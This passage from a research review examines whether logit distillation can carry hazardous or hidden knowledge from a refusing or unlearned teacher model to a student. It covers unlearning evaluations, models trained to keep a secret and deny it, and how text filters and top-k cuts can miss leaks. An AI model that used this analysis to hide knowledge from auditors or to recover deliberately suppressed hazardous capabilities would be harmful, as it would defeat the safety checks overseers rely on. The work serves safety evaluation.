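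With RMU, the lens found almost nothing, but another test restored the full original score. The knowledge was therefore still in the weights, and the lens presumably missed it because RMU had filled the hidden states with noise. An evaluator who used only the lens would have wrongly concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

NPO held up best in most of the tests, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. But it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of the missing accuracy may reflect general damage. The same applies to the refusal-trained model, whose MMLU score fell to 49.7%. In longer versions of one recovery test, all three models regained the hazardous knowledge in full.

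This refusal-trained model differs from the ones Epifantsev and colleagues tested, which refused questions in conversation but still picked the right letters on multiple-choice questions. Łucki and colleagues trained theirs on questions about the same subject, with the full text of the correct option as the rejected reply, which may have taught it to avoid correct answers in the exam too.

### Models trained to keep a secret

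Hazardous knowledge is hard to check because nobody has a full list of what a model knows. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide a harmless secret of their choice. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play the game Taboo. Each copy gave hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data, so the copy had to infer it from example hints.

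The models never revealed their secret word when asked directly. The researchers applied the logit lens to layer 32 while the models gave hints. They averaged the probabilities over the whole reply and excluded every word the reply contained. Over ten prompts, the secret word was the top remaining token at least once for 35% of the models and among the top five at least once for 75%. On any single reply, the figures were 16.5% and 35%. A different language model that only read the hints did better, guessing the word at least once for 95% of the models.

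Even these lens figures may be too high. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025), a follow-up, explains in a footnote that an earlier draft used training data without any unrelated conversations. This biased the hidden states towards the secret and made methods that read them "unrealistically effective" for Taboo. The May models seem to have had the same kind of training data.

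For the follow-up, the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations and added two other kinds of secret, the user's gender and an instruction hidden in a simple code. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret with or without the lens readings. On ordinary prompts, the readings improved its guesses in most settings. Readings from the original models, which had no secret, generally didn't help, so the signal came from the secret.

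When the auditor worked from replies to direct questions about the secret, the lens helped less, and for Taboo it hardly helped at all. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without working out the secret, so the hidden states behind the refusal often don't contain it. Similarly, a model may refuse a hazardous request as soon as it recognizes the subject, and a lens on that refusal would then find no answer, even if the model has learned one.

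The most successful methods in the follow-up used only the models' inputs and outputs, and they revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. In those two settings, the final output probabilities contained the secret, even though the models denied knowing it when asked.

### Signs of harm behind matched refusals

Models that refuse equally often can still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained open Qwen1.5 models of three sizes in two ways. Some received only safety training, on 1,000 examples, while others were first trained on 1,000 harmful replies and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both groups almost never complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

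The researchers used a variant of the logit lens that uses the model's derivatives to estimate how the later layers would transform a hidden state. At four points in each reply, they took the top 20 tokens from the middle and later layers, and an AI judge counted the ones that named a harmful goal or a means to it. At all three sizes, models that had previously undergone harmful training had more such tokens on average. The difference was small. It was largest for the 4-billion-parameter model, where it averaged about 0.1 tokens per list of 20 and peaked at about 0.26 near the middle layer.

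In one case, the lens showed "phishing" while the model was refusing a request that involved deceiving people. That word names the kind of request, which a model can recognize without knowing how to carry it out. These readings are therefore better evidence of what a model recognizes than of what it could explain. They do suggest that some effects of the earlier training survived safety training. When the researchers later gave both kinds of model the same harmful training, the previously exposed ones also became harmful faster at first.

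### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured models' recognition of harm directly and found that they represent it separately from the decision to refuse. The study examined hidden states in two Llama chat models and one Qwen chat model at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that separate the request from the reply. The hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and mainly by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. Harmful requests that the model answered anyway were closer to refused harmful requests at the first position and to answered harmless requests at the second.

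To test whether the model uses this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction", the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. They added it to the hidden states of harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The model now tended to reply that it could. When they added a refusal direction instead, the model still tended to reply "No". The refusal direction therefore makes refusals more likely without changing the model's judgment of the request.

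*HARC* (2026) compares the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and finds them most alike around layer 12 and most different in layers 20 to 28. *SafeDepth* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, to detect danger. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe detected danger at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), harmfulness is already detectable in base models, before any refusal training. In six Qwen models that reason before replying, the computation that produces refusals was concentrated at the start of the answer, which fits the high KL divergence at the first few tokens.

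If refusal training mostly connects an existing sense of harm to a refusal, it probably doesn't delete what the model knows about the subject. But this argument is indirect, because a model could recognize every question about baking as forbidden without knowing what makes bread rise.

### A separate mechanism for producing harmful answers

Studies that switch refusals off come closer to testing the knowledge itself. They find that a model can stop refusing and still keep much of its knowledge, though its answers sometimes get worse. In one of the recovery tests by Łucki and colleagues, a model again picked many correct options on WMDP, but its replies in conversation were often wrong and overconfident.

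Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. They scored every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They then removed the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

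Removing the weights that researchers had linked to harmful answers sharply reduced those answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen2.5 models, even in tests that bypassed their refusals. A model that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. General ability mostly survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Weights identified using one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. After the removal, the models could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain why they were harmful.

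The knowledge seems to have largely survived too. Fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers, though some replies had the form of a harmful answer without usable content. The main harm score measures how willing and specific a reply is, so it can't show whether the recovered information was correct.

The experiments also suggest that safety training does more than add a refusal on top of an unchanged model. In several model families, the weights behind harmful answers were easier to separate from the rest in the trained versions than in the base versions. In OLMo 3, which has published versions from each stage of training, the researchers could not impair harmful answers without relying on refusal until the preference-training stage. So preference training appears to reorganize how a model produces harmful answers, even if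 it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. In a control experiment, the researchers could not separate out ordinary factual knowledge in the same way.

### What a student trained on probabilities can't see

In logit distillation, the student never receives the teacher's hidden states. In the refusal-trained model of Łucki and colleagues, much of the hazardous knowledge could be read from an earlier layer with the logit lens, but the final probabilities did little better than guessing on the same questions. A student trained to copy those final probabilities would learn little about the right answers. The teacher's probabilities on other text might reveal more, as they did when Patil and colleagues reworded their questions.

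A model's output probabilities can fail to reflect what it knows even when no one has tried to hide that knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open chat models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. It measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83.

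The researchers scored the answers using the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct. They also scored them using a probe on the hidden states, trained on about 2,000 other questions. The probe detected more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Some of the gap may come from the probe's extra training, which taught it what a correct answer looks like in the hidden states.

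For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model still gave that answer a small probability, which logit distillation would pass on to a student along with the larger probabilities of the wrong answers.

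## How could training on a teacher's probabilities carry an unspoken answer to a student?

A student can learn an answer its teacher never writes if the transfer text contains a position where the teacher's next-token probabilities depend on that answer. The loss in logit distillation compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so the student learns about the answer at that position even when a different token comes next.

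### What the student sees, and who can see it

Anyone with a teacher's weights can train a student on the teacher's full probabilities, as Ghita and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained only on positions in the teacher's replies, not in the prompts.

Storing a teacher's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Logit Sampling*). Many developers therefore keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published methods that keep between 10 and 128 tokens.

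Storing a language model's final hidden state g is a more compact way to keep all the logits. The model computes them as z = Ug + b, where U is the output matrix and b is an optional constant for each token, so anyone with g, U and any b can rebuild them. In Qwen3-8B, g has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 152,000 entries. Khanbayov and Kurban report that DeepSeek uses this method, and their figures for Qwen3-8B show how much the storage options differ in size.

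| What the developer stores at each position | Size | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 303,872 bytes | The developer and anyone with the weights |
| Final hidden state | 8,192 bytes | The developer and anyone with the weights |
| Top 256 probabilities | 1,536 bytes | The same people and, for a few tokens, users of some interfaces |
| The next token only | 4 bytes | Anyone who can use the model |

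Someone with the full probabilities and U can also solve for g. A student trained to match the full probabilities is therefore training on everything in the teacher's final hidden state that affects the next token, but it gets nothing directly from earlier layers.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorised distillation may draw on a teacher's internal probabilities or hidden states, while malicious actors often have only its outputs. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, consider interfaces that return text or logits. They measure what the logits add with the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Z the teacher's logits and Y the true next token. This is how much the logits reveal about the context beyond what the next token reveals. It is zero if the logits put all their weight on the next token,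 and logit distillation then becomes ordinary training on text. Fang and colleagues use the measure to design a defence that alters the logits before users see them. It covers information on all subjects, so a high value doesn't show that any of the information is hazardous.

### How the loss moves a single token

Training changes the student's weights by way of its logits, so the effect on one token comes down to the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit. As before, pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token i at temperature τ, and zᵢ is now the student's logit. Only one part of the forward KL divergence depends on the student, the sum of −pⱼ log qⱼ over all tokens j. Differentiating the softmax gives

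$$\frac{\partial \log q_j}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - q_i\big)$$

where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by −pⱼ and adding up over j, with the teacher's probabilities summing to one, leaves

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Hinton and colleagues derived the same expression in 2015. With the usual factor of τ² in front of the loss, it becomes τ(qᵢ − pᵢ). Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a token's logit rises if the student gives the token less probability than the teacher does, and falls if the student gives it more. This happens to every token in the vocabulary at once, whichever token comes next in the transfer text.

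In text distillation, the gradient is qᵢ − 1 for the token that the teacher sampled and qᵢ for every other token. Training therefore lowers the logit of every unsampled token by an amount that depends only on the student. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) makes a similar point about a loss that scores whole replies sampled from the student. If the student gives two unsampled tokens the same probability, both get the same update, even if one is a good alternative and the other an error according to the teacher's probabilities.

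Over many samples, these updates average out to qᵢ − pᵢ, because the teacher samples token i with probability pᵢ. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a single token sampled from the teacher as an unbiased estimate of the forward KL divergence. But if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001, the updates push it down slightly in 999 samples out of 1,000 and up sharply in one. If the student's training text lacks that one sample, the updates only push the token down.

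### A teacher with a secret password

Suppose a developer has taught a teacher that a password is "marigold" and trained it to keep the password secret. When someone asks for the password, the teacher opens its reply with "I" (as in "I can't share that") with a probability of 0.989, "Sorry" with a probability of 0.010 and "Sure" with a probability of 0.001. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores all other openings. Applying a temperature of 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling so they sum to 1, which gives about 0.883, 0.089 and 0.028.

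If a student gives "Sure" a probability of one in a million and otherwise opens its replies much as the teacher does, the gradient on the logit of "Sure" is about −0.001 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, with the factor of τ² included, it is about −0.054, more than 50 times as strong.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, argue that temperature changes what a student learns from forward KL, and note that most work on distilling language models leaves the temperature at 1. They distilled GPT-2 XL into the smallest GPT-2 model (about 0.1 billion parameters) and scored the student's replies on three instruction-following tests by their overlap with reference answers. Tuning the temperature raised the average score from 19.7 to 25.5 for forward KL, but only from 23.2 to 23.7 for reverse KL. These scores can't show whether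 the student had picked up facts from unlikely tokens.

Reverse KL would teach the student much less about "Sure". Its gradient at a temperature of 1 is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}_{\text{rev}}}{\partial z_i} = q_i\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \text{KL}_{\text{rev}}\right)$$

The factor qᵢ in front shrinks the whole expression when the student gives a token a very low probability. In the example, the gradient is about 145 times weaker than with forward KL. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the gradient vanishes as the student's probability approaches zero, and adds that this slows learning without changing which student would be the best match.

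A student that copies all three opening probabilities exactly learns how often the teacher complies, but not what the password is. The password affects the teacher's probabilities one position later. Suppose that the password, "marigold", is a single token, and that the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6 after "Sure". The whole answer then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. A developer who collects 1,000 replies has a chance of 1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%, of getting the password at least once.

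Logit distillation on the same 1,000 replies does somewhat better. It needs only one reply that opens with "Sure", because the teacher's probabilities at the next position include 0.6 for "marigold" whether or not the teacher went on to name the password. The chance that at least one of the replies opens with "Sure" is about 63%. The gradient on "marigold" at that next position is about −0.6, some 600 times as large as the gradient on "Sure" at the first position.

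The modest difference between 45% and 63% matters for filtering. Suppose the developer deletes every reply that contains the password. A reply that opens with "Sure" but doesn't go on to give the password passes the filter, and the teacher's probabilities for that reply, which the student trains on, still include 0.6 for "marigold". The chance of at least one such reply among 1,000 is about 33%. A text filter can therefore miss a leak in the probabilities. These numbers come from the example, and a real teacher's could be very different.

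If no reply in the transfer text opens with "Sure", the student never trains at the position where the password would come next. Its probability for "marigold" after "Sure" stays roughly where it was before distillation, say one in 50,000. Even if the student matched the teacher perfectly everywhere it trained, it would give the full answer about 2 times in 100 million, 30,000 times less often than the teacher.

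The opening can also get into the transfer text if the student writes that text. Piskorz and colleagues treat the source of the transfer text and the direction of the KL divergence as separate choices. The source determines which prefixes appear in training, a prefix being the text before a given position. The direction determines how the loss compares the two models after each prefix. A student that hasn't yet learned to refuse might open with "Sure" in 300 of its first 1,000 replies. The teacher would then give "marigold" a probability of 0.6 at one position in each of those 300 replies. The same training also teaches the student to open with "I", so these prefixes become rarer, but by then the student may have learned the password. The Gemma 3 report cites a method of this kind, though it is unclear whether the students already refused at that stage.

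An experiment by Piskorz and colleagues shows how much a teacher's probabilities may depend on the prefix. They instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and checked how often its student later replied in Spanish. With student-written text and reverse KL, the student mostly kept to English, but with every other combination of text and loss, it switched almost completely to Spanish. They hypothesize that after a passage in English, the teacher still assigns a high probability to continuing in English, despite its instructions. The password example similarly assumes that the teacher stops protecting the secret once the text before it is no longer a refusal. This is plausible for ordinary refusal training, since Qi and colleagues found that a refusing model's predictions come close to those of its base model a few tokens into a harmful answer. After their deeper training, the 0.6 would probably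 be much lower.

### What each kind of transfer text can carry

A developer's transfer text might include refused requests followed by refusals, documents about the hazardous subject, and text on unrelated subjects. The mechanism has different consequences for each. No experiment has compared the three for a hazardous subject, so the account below is inferred from the gradient and the measurements in earlier sections.

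When a teacher refuses a dangerous request, its probabilities mainly convey its tendency to refuse and how likely it was to comply. The probabilities for the first token include the openings of possible answers, but these reveal little about the subject unless the whole answer is a single token. Later in the refusal, the likely alternatives are other ways of declining. A long refusal that explains what is dangerous about the request could reveal a little more. If the teacher refused without working out the answer, as Cywiński and colleagues think their secret-keeping models did, its probabilities during the refusal would contain none of the answer.

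A few compliant replies among thousands of refusals would have little effect on any one training step. Piskorz and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how strongly the student's logits respond to its weights, a small change in the mix of prefixes causes a proportionally small change in the forward KL gradient. But the effect can build up over many steps. The gradient at the position after "Sure" stays large until the student has learned the password, while the gradients elsewhere fade as the student comes to match the teacher.

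Documents on the hazardous subject can carry the most knowledge from teacher to student, because refusal training has probably changed the teacher's probabilities very little on such text. But much of what a student learns from these documents doesn't count as a leak. If a page states that yeast makes dough rise, a control student trained on the page without the teacher learns it too. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the distilled student recalled facts worse than the student trained on text alone.

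The teacher adds most where the document is vague, wrong or incomplete. Suppose a developer edits the page so that it reads "the dough rises because of the gas inside it", and the teacher gives "yeast" a probability of 0.5 after "because of the". The control student trains towards "gas", and its probability for "yeast" falls. The distilled student's probability for "yeast" rises towards 0.5, although the word doesn't occur on the page. Removing particular details from a text is therefore less effective at keeping them from a distilled student than from a control student, but removing the whole page keeps them from both, at least by this route.

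The effect of unrelated text is the hardest to judge. On a page about bicycles, the teacher gives "yeast" a tiny probability at every position, and that probability depends on the text about bicycles. The probabilities of all the words at a position are computed from the same final hidden state, so they aren't independent. If the output matrix has similar rows for "yeast" and "dough", their probabilities will rise and fall together across many pages about other things. A student trained to match the full probabilities could learn from this that the two words are related, but it would still be far from knowing what yeast does.

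Copying could also affect subjects outside the training data, because a student uses the same weights for every subject. Matching the teacher on bicycles changes the weights the student would use for bread. If the two models started from the same weights, imitation on one subject might also move the student closer to the teacher on others. The gradient formula can't show how large this effect is, because it describes only the student's logits at one position, not how the resulting weight changes affect other outputs. The next two sections describe experiments on held-out facts and hidden behaviours that test the effect directly.

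### What a single sampled reply leaves out

Text distillation often uses only one sampled reply per prompt. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) studied how this affects the range of a student's replies. Their teacher was GPT-2, fine-tuned on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. Their ten students were copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and each trained on one teacher reply per question. They then generated 1,000 replies from each model, converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared how widely they varied. The student replies varied noticeably less than the teacher's.

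They also give a short proof. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and averaging several distributions never makes the average less spread out than they typically are. If pₛ is a student's distribution over replies, p_T is the teacher's and the averages are over students trained on different samples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \;\le\; H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \;\le\; H(p_T)$$

The first inequality always holds. The second is an assumption that the students, taken together, are no more spread out than the teacher. Cui and Pei checked it with a stand-in for entropy and found that it held for at least 99.96% of prompts at every teacher temperature they tried.

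The password example shows why the inequality matters for rare answers. If 10,000 students each memorised a single reply to the request for the password, about six would always reveal it and the others never would. Their average probability of revealing it would match the teacher's 0.0006, but a developer trains one student, and that student would almost certainly never reveal it. Real training falls between this extreme and exact copying, because a student sees many similar prompts and learns partly from what they have in common.

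Sampling more replies helped a little. Cui and Pei measured how well the variability of a student's replies to each question tracked the teacher's, and the squared correlation rose from 0.071 with one reply per question to 0.109 with three and 0.138 with five. A student trained on the reference answers, without a teacher, reached 0.151, so in this experiment even students trained on five replies per question matched the teacher's pattern less closely than one trained without distillation. In another of their experiments, where every student trained on the same fixed replies, the students varied slightly more than the teacher. The models are also tiny by current standards. The narrowing fits the sampling argument, but Cui and Pei measured variation among whole replies, so their results give no estimate of how often a rare answer would survive.

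### What keeping only the top tokens removes

Developers who keep only the teacher's top k probabilities also lose unlikely tokens, and the effect on the student depends on how the loss treats the missing ones. The simplest method sets their probabilities to zero. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient on a token's logit is then Mqᵢ − pᵢ if the token is kept and Mqᵢ if it isn't, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities and M is the sum of the kept pᵢ. Training therefore lowers the student's logit for a token whenever it falls below the cut, even if the teacher gave it a reasonable probability. In the password example, keeping only two tokens would teach the student never to open with "Sure", so it would refuse more reliably than its teacher.

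Training on only the teacher's few most likely tokens hurts ordinary learning too. Anshumann and colleagues trained students of 300 million parameters with a teacher of 3 billion. On ordinary text, a student trained without the teacher reached a loss of 2.81, and one trained on the teacher's full distribution reached 2.75. With only the top 3 tokens the loss was 3.04, much worse than with no teacher. It took around 300 tokens to get close to the full-distribution result, with a loss of 2.76.

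Other methods rescale each model's probabilities over the kept tokens to add up to one and compare only those. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss doesn't constrain the total probability outside the kept set. Suppose again that the developer keeps only "I" and "Sorry". A student that gives "I" 0.4945, "Sorry" 0.005 and "Sure" 0.5005 has the same ratio between the two kept tokens as the teacher, so its loss is zero even though it complies half the time. Real cut-offs keep many more tokens, but the problem still occurs. When Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B with the top 256 tokens, the student put 7.8% of its probability outside the kept set, compared with 2.2% for the teacher and 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. The excess went mostly to common word fragments such as "re" and "un". Adding the ordinary next-token loss shrank the gap about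 fourfold.

*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects the total by adding one artificial token that stands for all the tokens outside the top k. Anshumann and colleagues tested the same idea under the name "ghost token". The added token gives the student the teacher's combined probability for the unlikely tokens, which stops the student from drifting, but it doesn't distinguish "Yeast" from "Granite" if both are outside the top k.

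Random sampling preserves that difference. Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities instead of keeping the top ones. With about 12 different tokens per position, the student's loss matched that of full distillation. A token with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 draws, so a developer who samples to save space still passes it to the student in the right proportion if the transfer text is large enough.

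Keeping only the teacher's top probabilities loses no information if the cut-off is high enough. The teacher computes its logits from a hidden state of d numbers, so anyone with the output matrix can work out all the other probabilities from the top d + 1. For Qwen3-8B, that is 4,097 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed this threshold on seven open models, with a few qualifications. Every published method in their comparison used a cut-off at least 14 times below it.

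Researchers disagree about how much the dropped tokens matter. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that five tokens can hold more than 95% of the probability, which suggests the rest are negligible. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), keeping the top 128 tokens instead of all 32,768 raised the student's validation loss by 0.11. Khanbayov and Kurban found that dropping tokens had an effect in their own runs, but a smaller one than changing the teacher and student. They also cite work by Shen and colleagues on models that use software tools, in which the kept tokens held 99.99% of the probability but excluded some that were decisive for the task. This result is the most relevant to hazardous knowledge, because an answer the teacher refuses to give also has a small share of the probability but could matter a great deal.

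A cut-off mostly limits what refusals and unrelated text can carry, because tokens related to the answer have very low probabilities there. It gives no protection where the teacher is confident. After "Sure", the password is the teacher's most probable token, and "yeast" is the most probable next word on the edited page about bread, so both would remain even if the developer kept only one token per position. A later section describes an experiment on whether a top-k cut stops hidden preferences from passing to a student.

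## Can a teacher's probabilities teach facts that the training text leaves out?

A student can learn facts from its teacher's probabilities that its own training text leaves out. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with small models and random data, in which students trained on part of what a teacher had memorized could then recall much of the rest. In experiments with larger language models, distillation often lowered factual recall or reduced how much text students memorized, but those experiments mostly tested material that was probably in the students' training text.

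### Learning labels the student never saw

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave each input a random label to separate memorized facts from general patterns. A network could get these labels right only by memorizing them. They trained a teacher until it knew all the labels, then split its data in two. The student trained on the first part, with the teacher's output probabilities as its targets, and was then tested on the second. Without the teacher, a student could only guess on the second part.

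In the simplest case, the inputs were points on a plane with three possible labels, and the student trained on 60% of the points. A student trained on the true labels alone got about 30% of the other points right, which is about chance. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50% right. With 20 possible labels, the two students got 6% and 66% right. The teacher uses the same weights for every input, so memorizing the points the student didn't see also changed the teacher's probabilities at the points it did see.

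Real facts often come with patterns, so Behrens and Zdeborová also trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The teacher saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Networks tend to memorize the sums they have seen long before they discover the general rule, so stopping the training early produced a teacher that knew its own sums but couldn't do new ones. At a temperature of 10, this teacher's students did better on sums that the teacher had memorized but were left out of their own training than on sums neither model had seen. Students that trained on enough of the teacher's sums got all the left-out ones right, yet they were no better than the teacher on new sums.

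### When a teacher's logits reveal its weights

In logistic regression, a simple linear model, a student can recover all of the teacher's weights from the logits for d independent inputs, where d is the number of weights. The model multiplies each of the d numbers in an input by a weight and adds the results to get a single logit, whose sign determines the label. Each logit therefore gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights, and d independent equations have only one solution.

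Suppose each input has two numbers, and the teacher gives (1, 1) a logit of 2 and (2, 1) a logit of 5. Only the weights 3 and −1 fit both. These weights give the held-out input (1, 4) a logit of 3 − 4 = −1, so the student can correctly label it negative. A student trained only on the labels of the first two inputs could learn the weights 1 and 1, which also make both logits positive but give the held-out input the wrong label.

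If the teacher memorized n examples and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, the student has ρn equations, so it can recover the teacher when

$$\rho n \ge d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}$$

Behrens and Zdeborová call this the identifiability threshold. A linear model can memorize random labels for only about 2d examples, so complete recovery of memorized labels is possible only when n/d lies between 1/ρ and 2. This requires the student to see at least half of the examples. In an experiment with d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, the predicted threshold was 1.25, and the student got at least 99% of the held-out labels right once n/d reached about 1.26. Somewhat below the threshold, students still did slightly better than chance.

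With more labels, the range in which a student can recover everything gets wider. The teacher can memorize more examples, while the student needs about the same number as before because each one comes with a logit for every label. A language model's "labels" are its whole vocabulary, but its logits aren't a linear function of its weights, so a student can match its teacher closely on two million tokens and still differ from it elsewhere. This is true even though each position in the transfer text gives up to 4,096 independent numbers from Qwen3-8B, so two million tokens would supply as many numbers as the model has weights.

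Even networks with a single hidden layer behaved less simply than the linear model. Some students appeared to memorize the teacher's probabilities for the inputs they saw, which only partly helped them on held-out inputs. Others learned to match the teacher on every input. In one set of runs, a student switched from the first solution to the second during training, and its accuracy on both seen and held-out inputs jumped to 100%.

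### Why the smallest probabilities mattered

The temperature had a large effect on what students learned about held-out examples. At a very low temperature, the teacher gives almost all the probability to the most likely answer, so the student learns little more than the label. In the experiment with sums, students trained at a temperature of 0.1 performed the same whichever teacher they had. At a temperature of 10, they learned much more about the sums the teacher had memorized. An infinite temperature would make all the probabilities equal and erase this information.

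Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which probabilities carried the information, using networks with one hidden layer, 100 labels and a temperature of 20. When they removed every example of one label from the student's training data, the student still recognized held-out examples of that label at a high rate. When they kept those examples but set the label's probability to zero on all examples of other labels, accuracy on that label collapsed and accuracy on the other labels hardly changed. So the student learned most of what it knew about a label's held-out examples from the probabilities the teacher gave that label on other inputs, as in the experiment by Hinton and colleagues with the missing 3s.

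Setting the smallest of the 100 probabilities to zero on every example was enough to damage recovery badly in cases where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher. Setting 10 or 50 of them to zero was worse. One reason is that small probabilities reveal as much about the logits as large ones do, because for any two labels i and j

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\tau}$$

where p and z are the teacher's probabilities and logits, and τ is the temperature. Replacing a probability with zero removes that information and, as with the top-k cuts in the previous section, pushes the student's logit for that label down. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of keeping only the top k probabilities may therefore prevent this kind of recovery. They didn't test a top-k cut on a language model.

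### A test with GPT-2

The experiment closest to a language model used GPT-2 with an added classification layer. The data were 6,000 sequences of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, with each sequence randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. The teacher trained on all the sequences, and the students trained on its probabilities for some of them at a temperature of 20. The teacher and students had the same architecture and had already gone through GPT-2's ordinary pre-training.

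| Share of the sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the sequences it didn't see |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

The student that saw only 1,200 of the sequences got about 1,000 of the other 4,800 right, although no rule connects the numbers with the classes. None of the students matched the teacher completely, even after Behrens and Zdeborová tried various settings.

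The June 2025 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* has a placeholder, "XX%", where the teacher's accuracy should be. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, doesn't give the figure either. The teacher was probably right on nearly all the sequences, because its students learned the sequences' classes from it and scored about 99.5% on the ones they trained on.

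This experiment is still far from the case of a language model that refuses. Nobody had trained the teacher to hide the classes, so it presumably gave the right one a high probability for held-out sequences. The students trained on the probabilities of all 1,000 classes at a high temperature, and only on this one task, until they fitted it almost perfectly. The held-out sequences were also close to the training sequences. With 6,000 sequences of three numbers, each number from 1 to 1,000 appears about 18 times, so the students had trained on nearly all the numbers in the held-out sequences, but in other combinations. If a developer removed every page about baking from the transfer text, the gap between the student's training data and the teacher's knowledge would be much wider.

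An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, reports that students also learned unseen labels by matching the similarities between the teacher's internal representations of different inputs. Hidden states can therefore carry this information too, which matters for developers who also distil from them.

### Distillation when the text already states the fact

In experiments with larger language models, the effect of distillation on factual recall depended on the student's stage of training. As an earlier section mentioned, a student that He and colleagues distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher recalled facts slightly worse than a control student trained on the same text. They distilled instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters into 1-billion-parameter students. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens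 (pre-training). Others had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion (mid-training). The text for both stages came from the same mixture.

In pre-training, a moderate weight on forward KL improved factual recall compared with the control. In mid-training, none of the settings He and colleagues tried beat the control on recall, though distillation still improved reasoning. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and half the weight on forward KL, the average score on three factual tests was 29.0%, slightly below the control's 30.3%.

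Their explanation starts with the teacher's certainty, which they measured by the entropy of its probabilities at the first token of the answer. Low entropy means high certainty. They sorted the test facts by certainty into five equal groups. By the end of ordinary pre-training, without distillation, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and only 5% in the least certain. So most of the facts still to be learned in mid-training were ones the teacher was unsure about. On the least certain group, the combined loss pushed the student towards the correct token about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

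The figure of one half follows almost directly from the loss. At a temperature of 1, with a weight α on forward KL and 1 − α on next-token prediction, the student's best probability for a token at a given position is

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p$$

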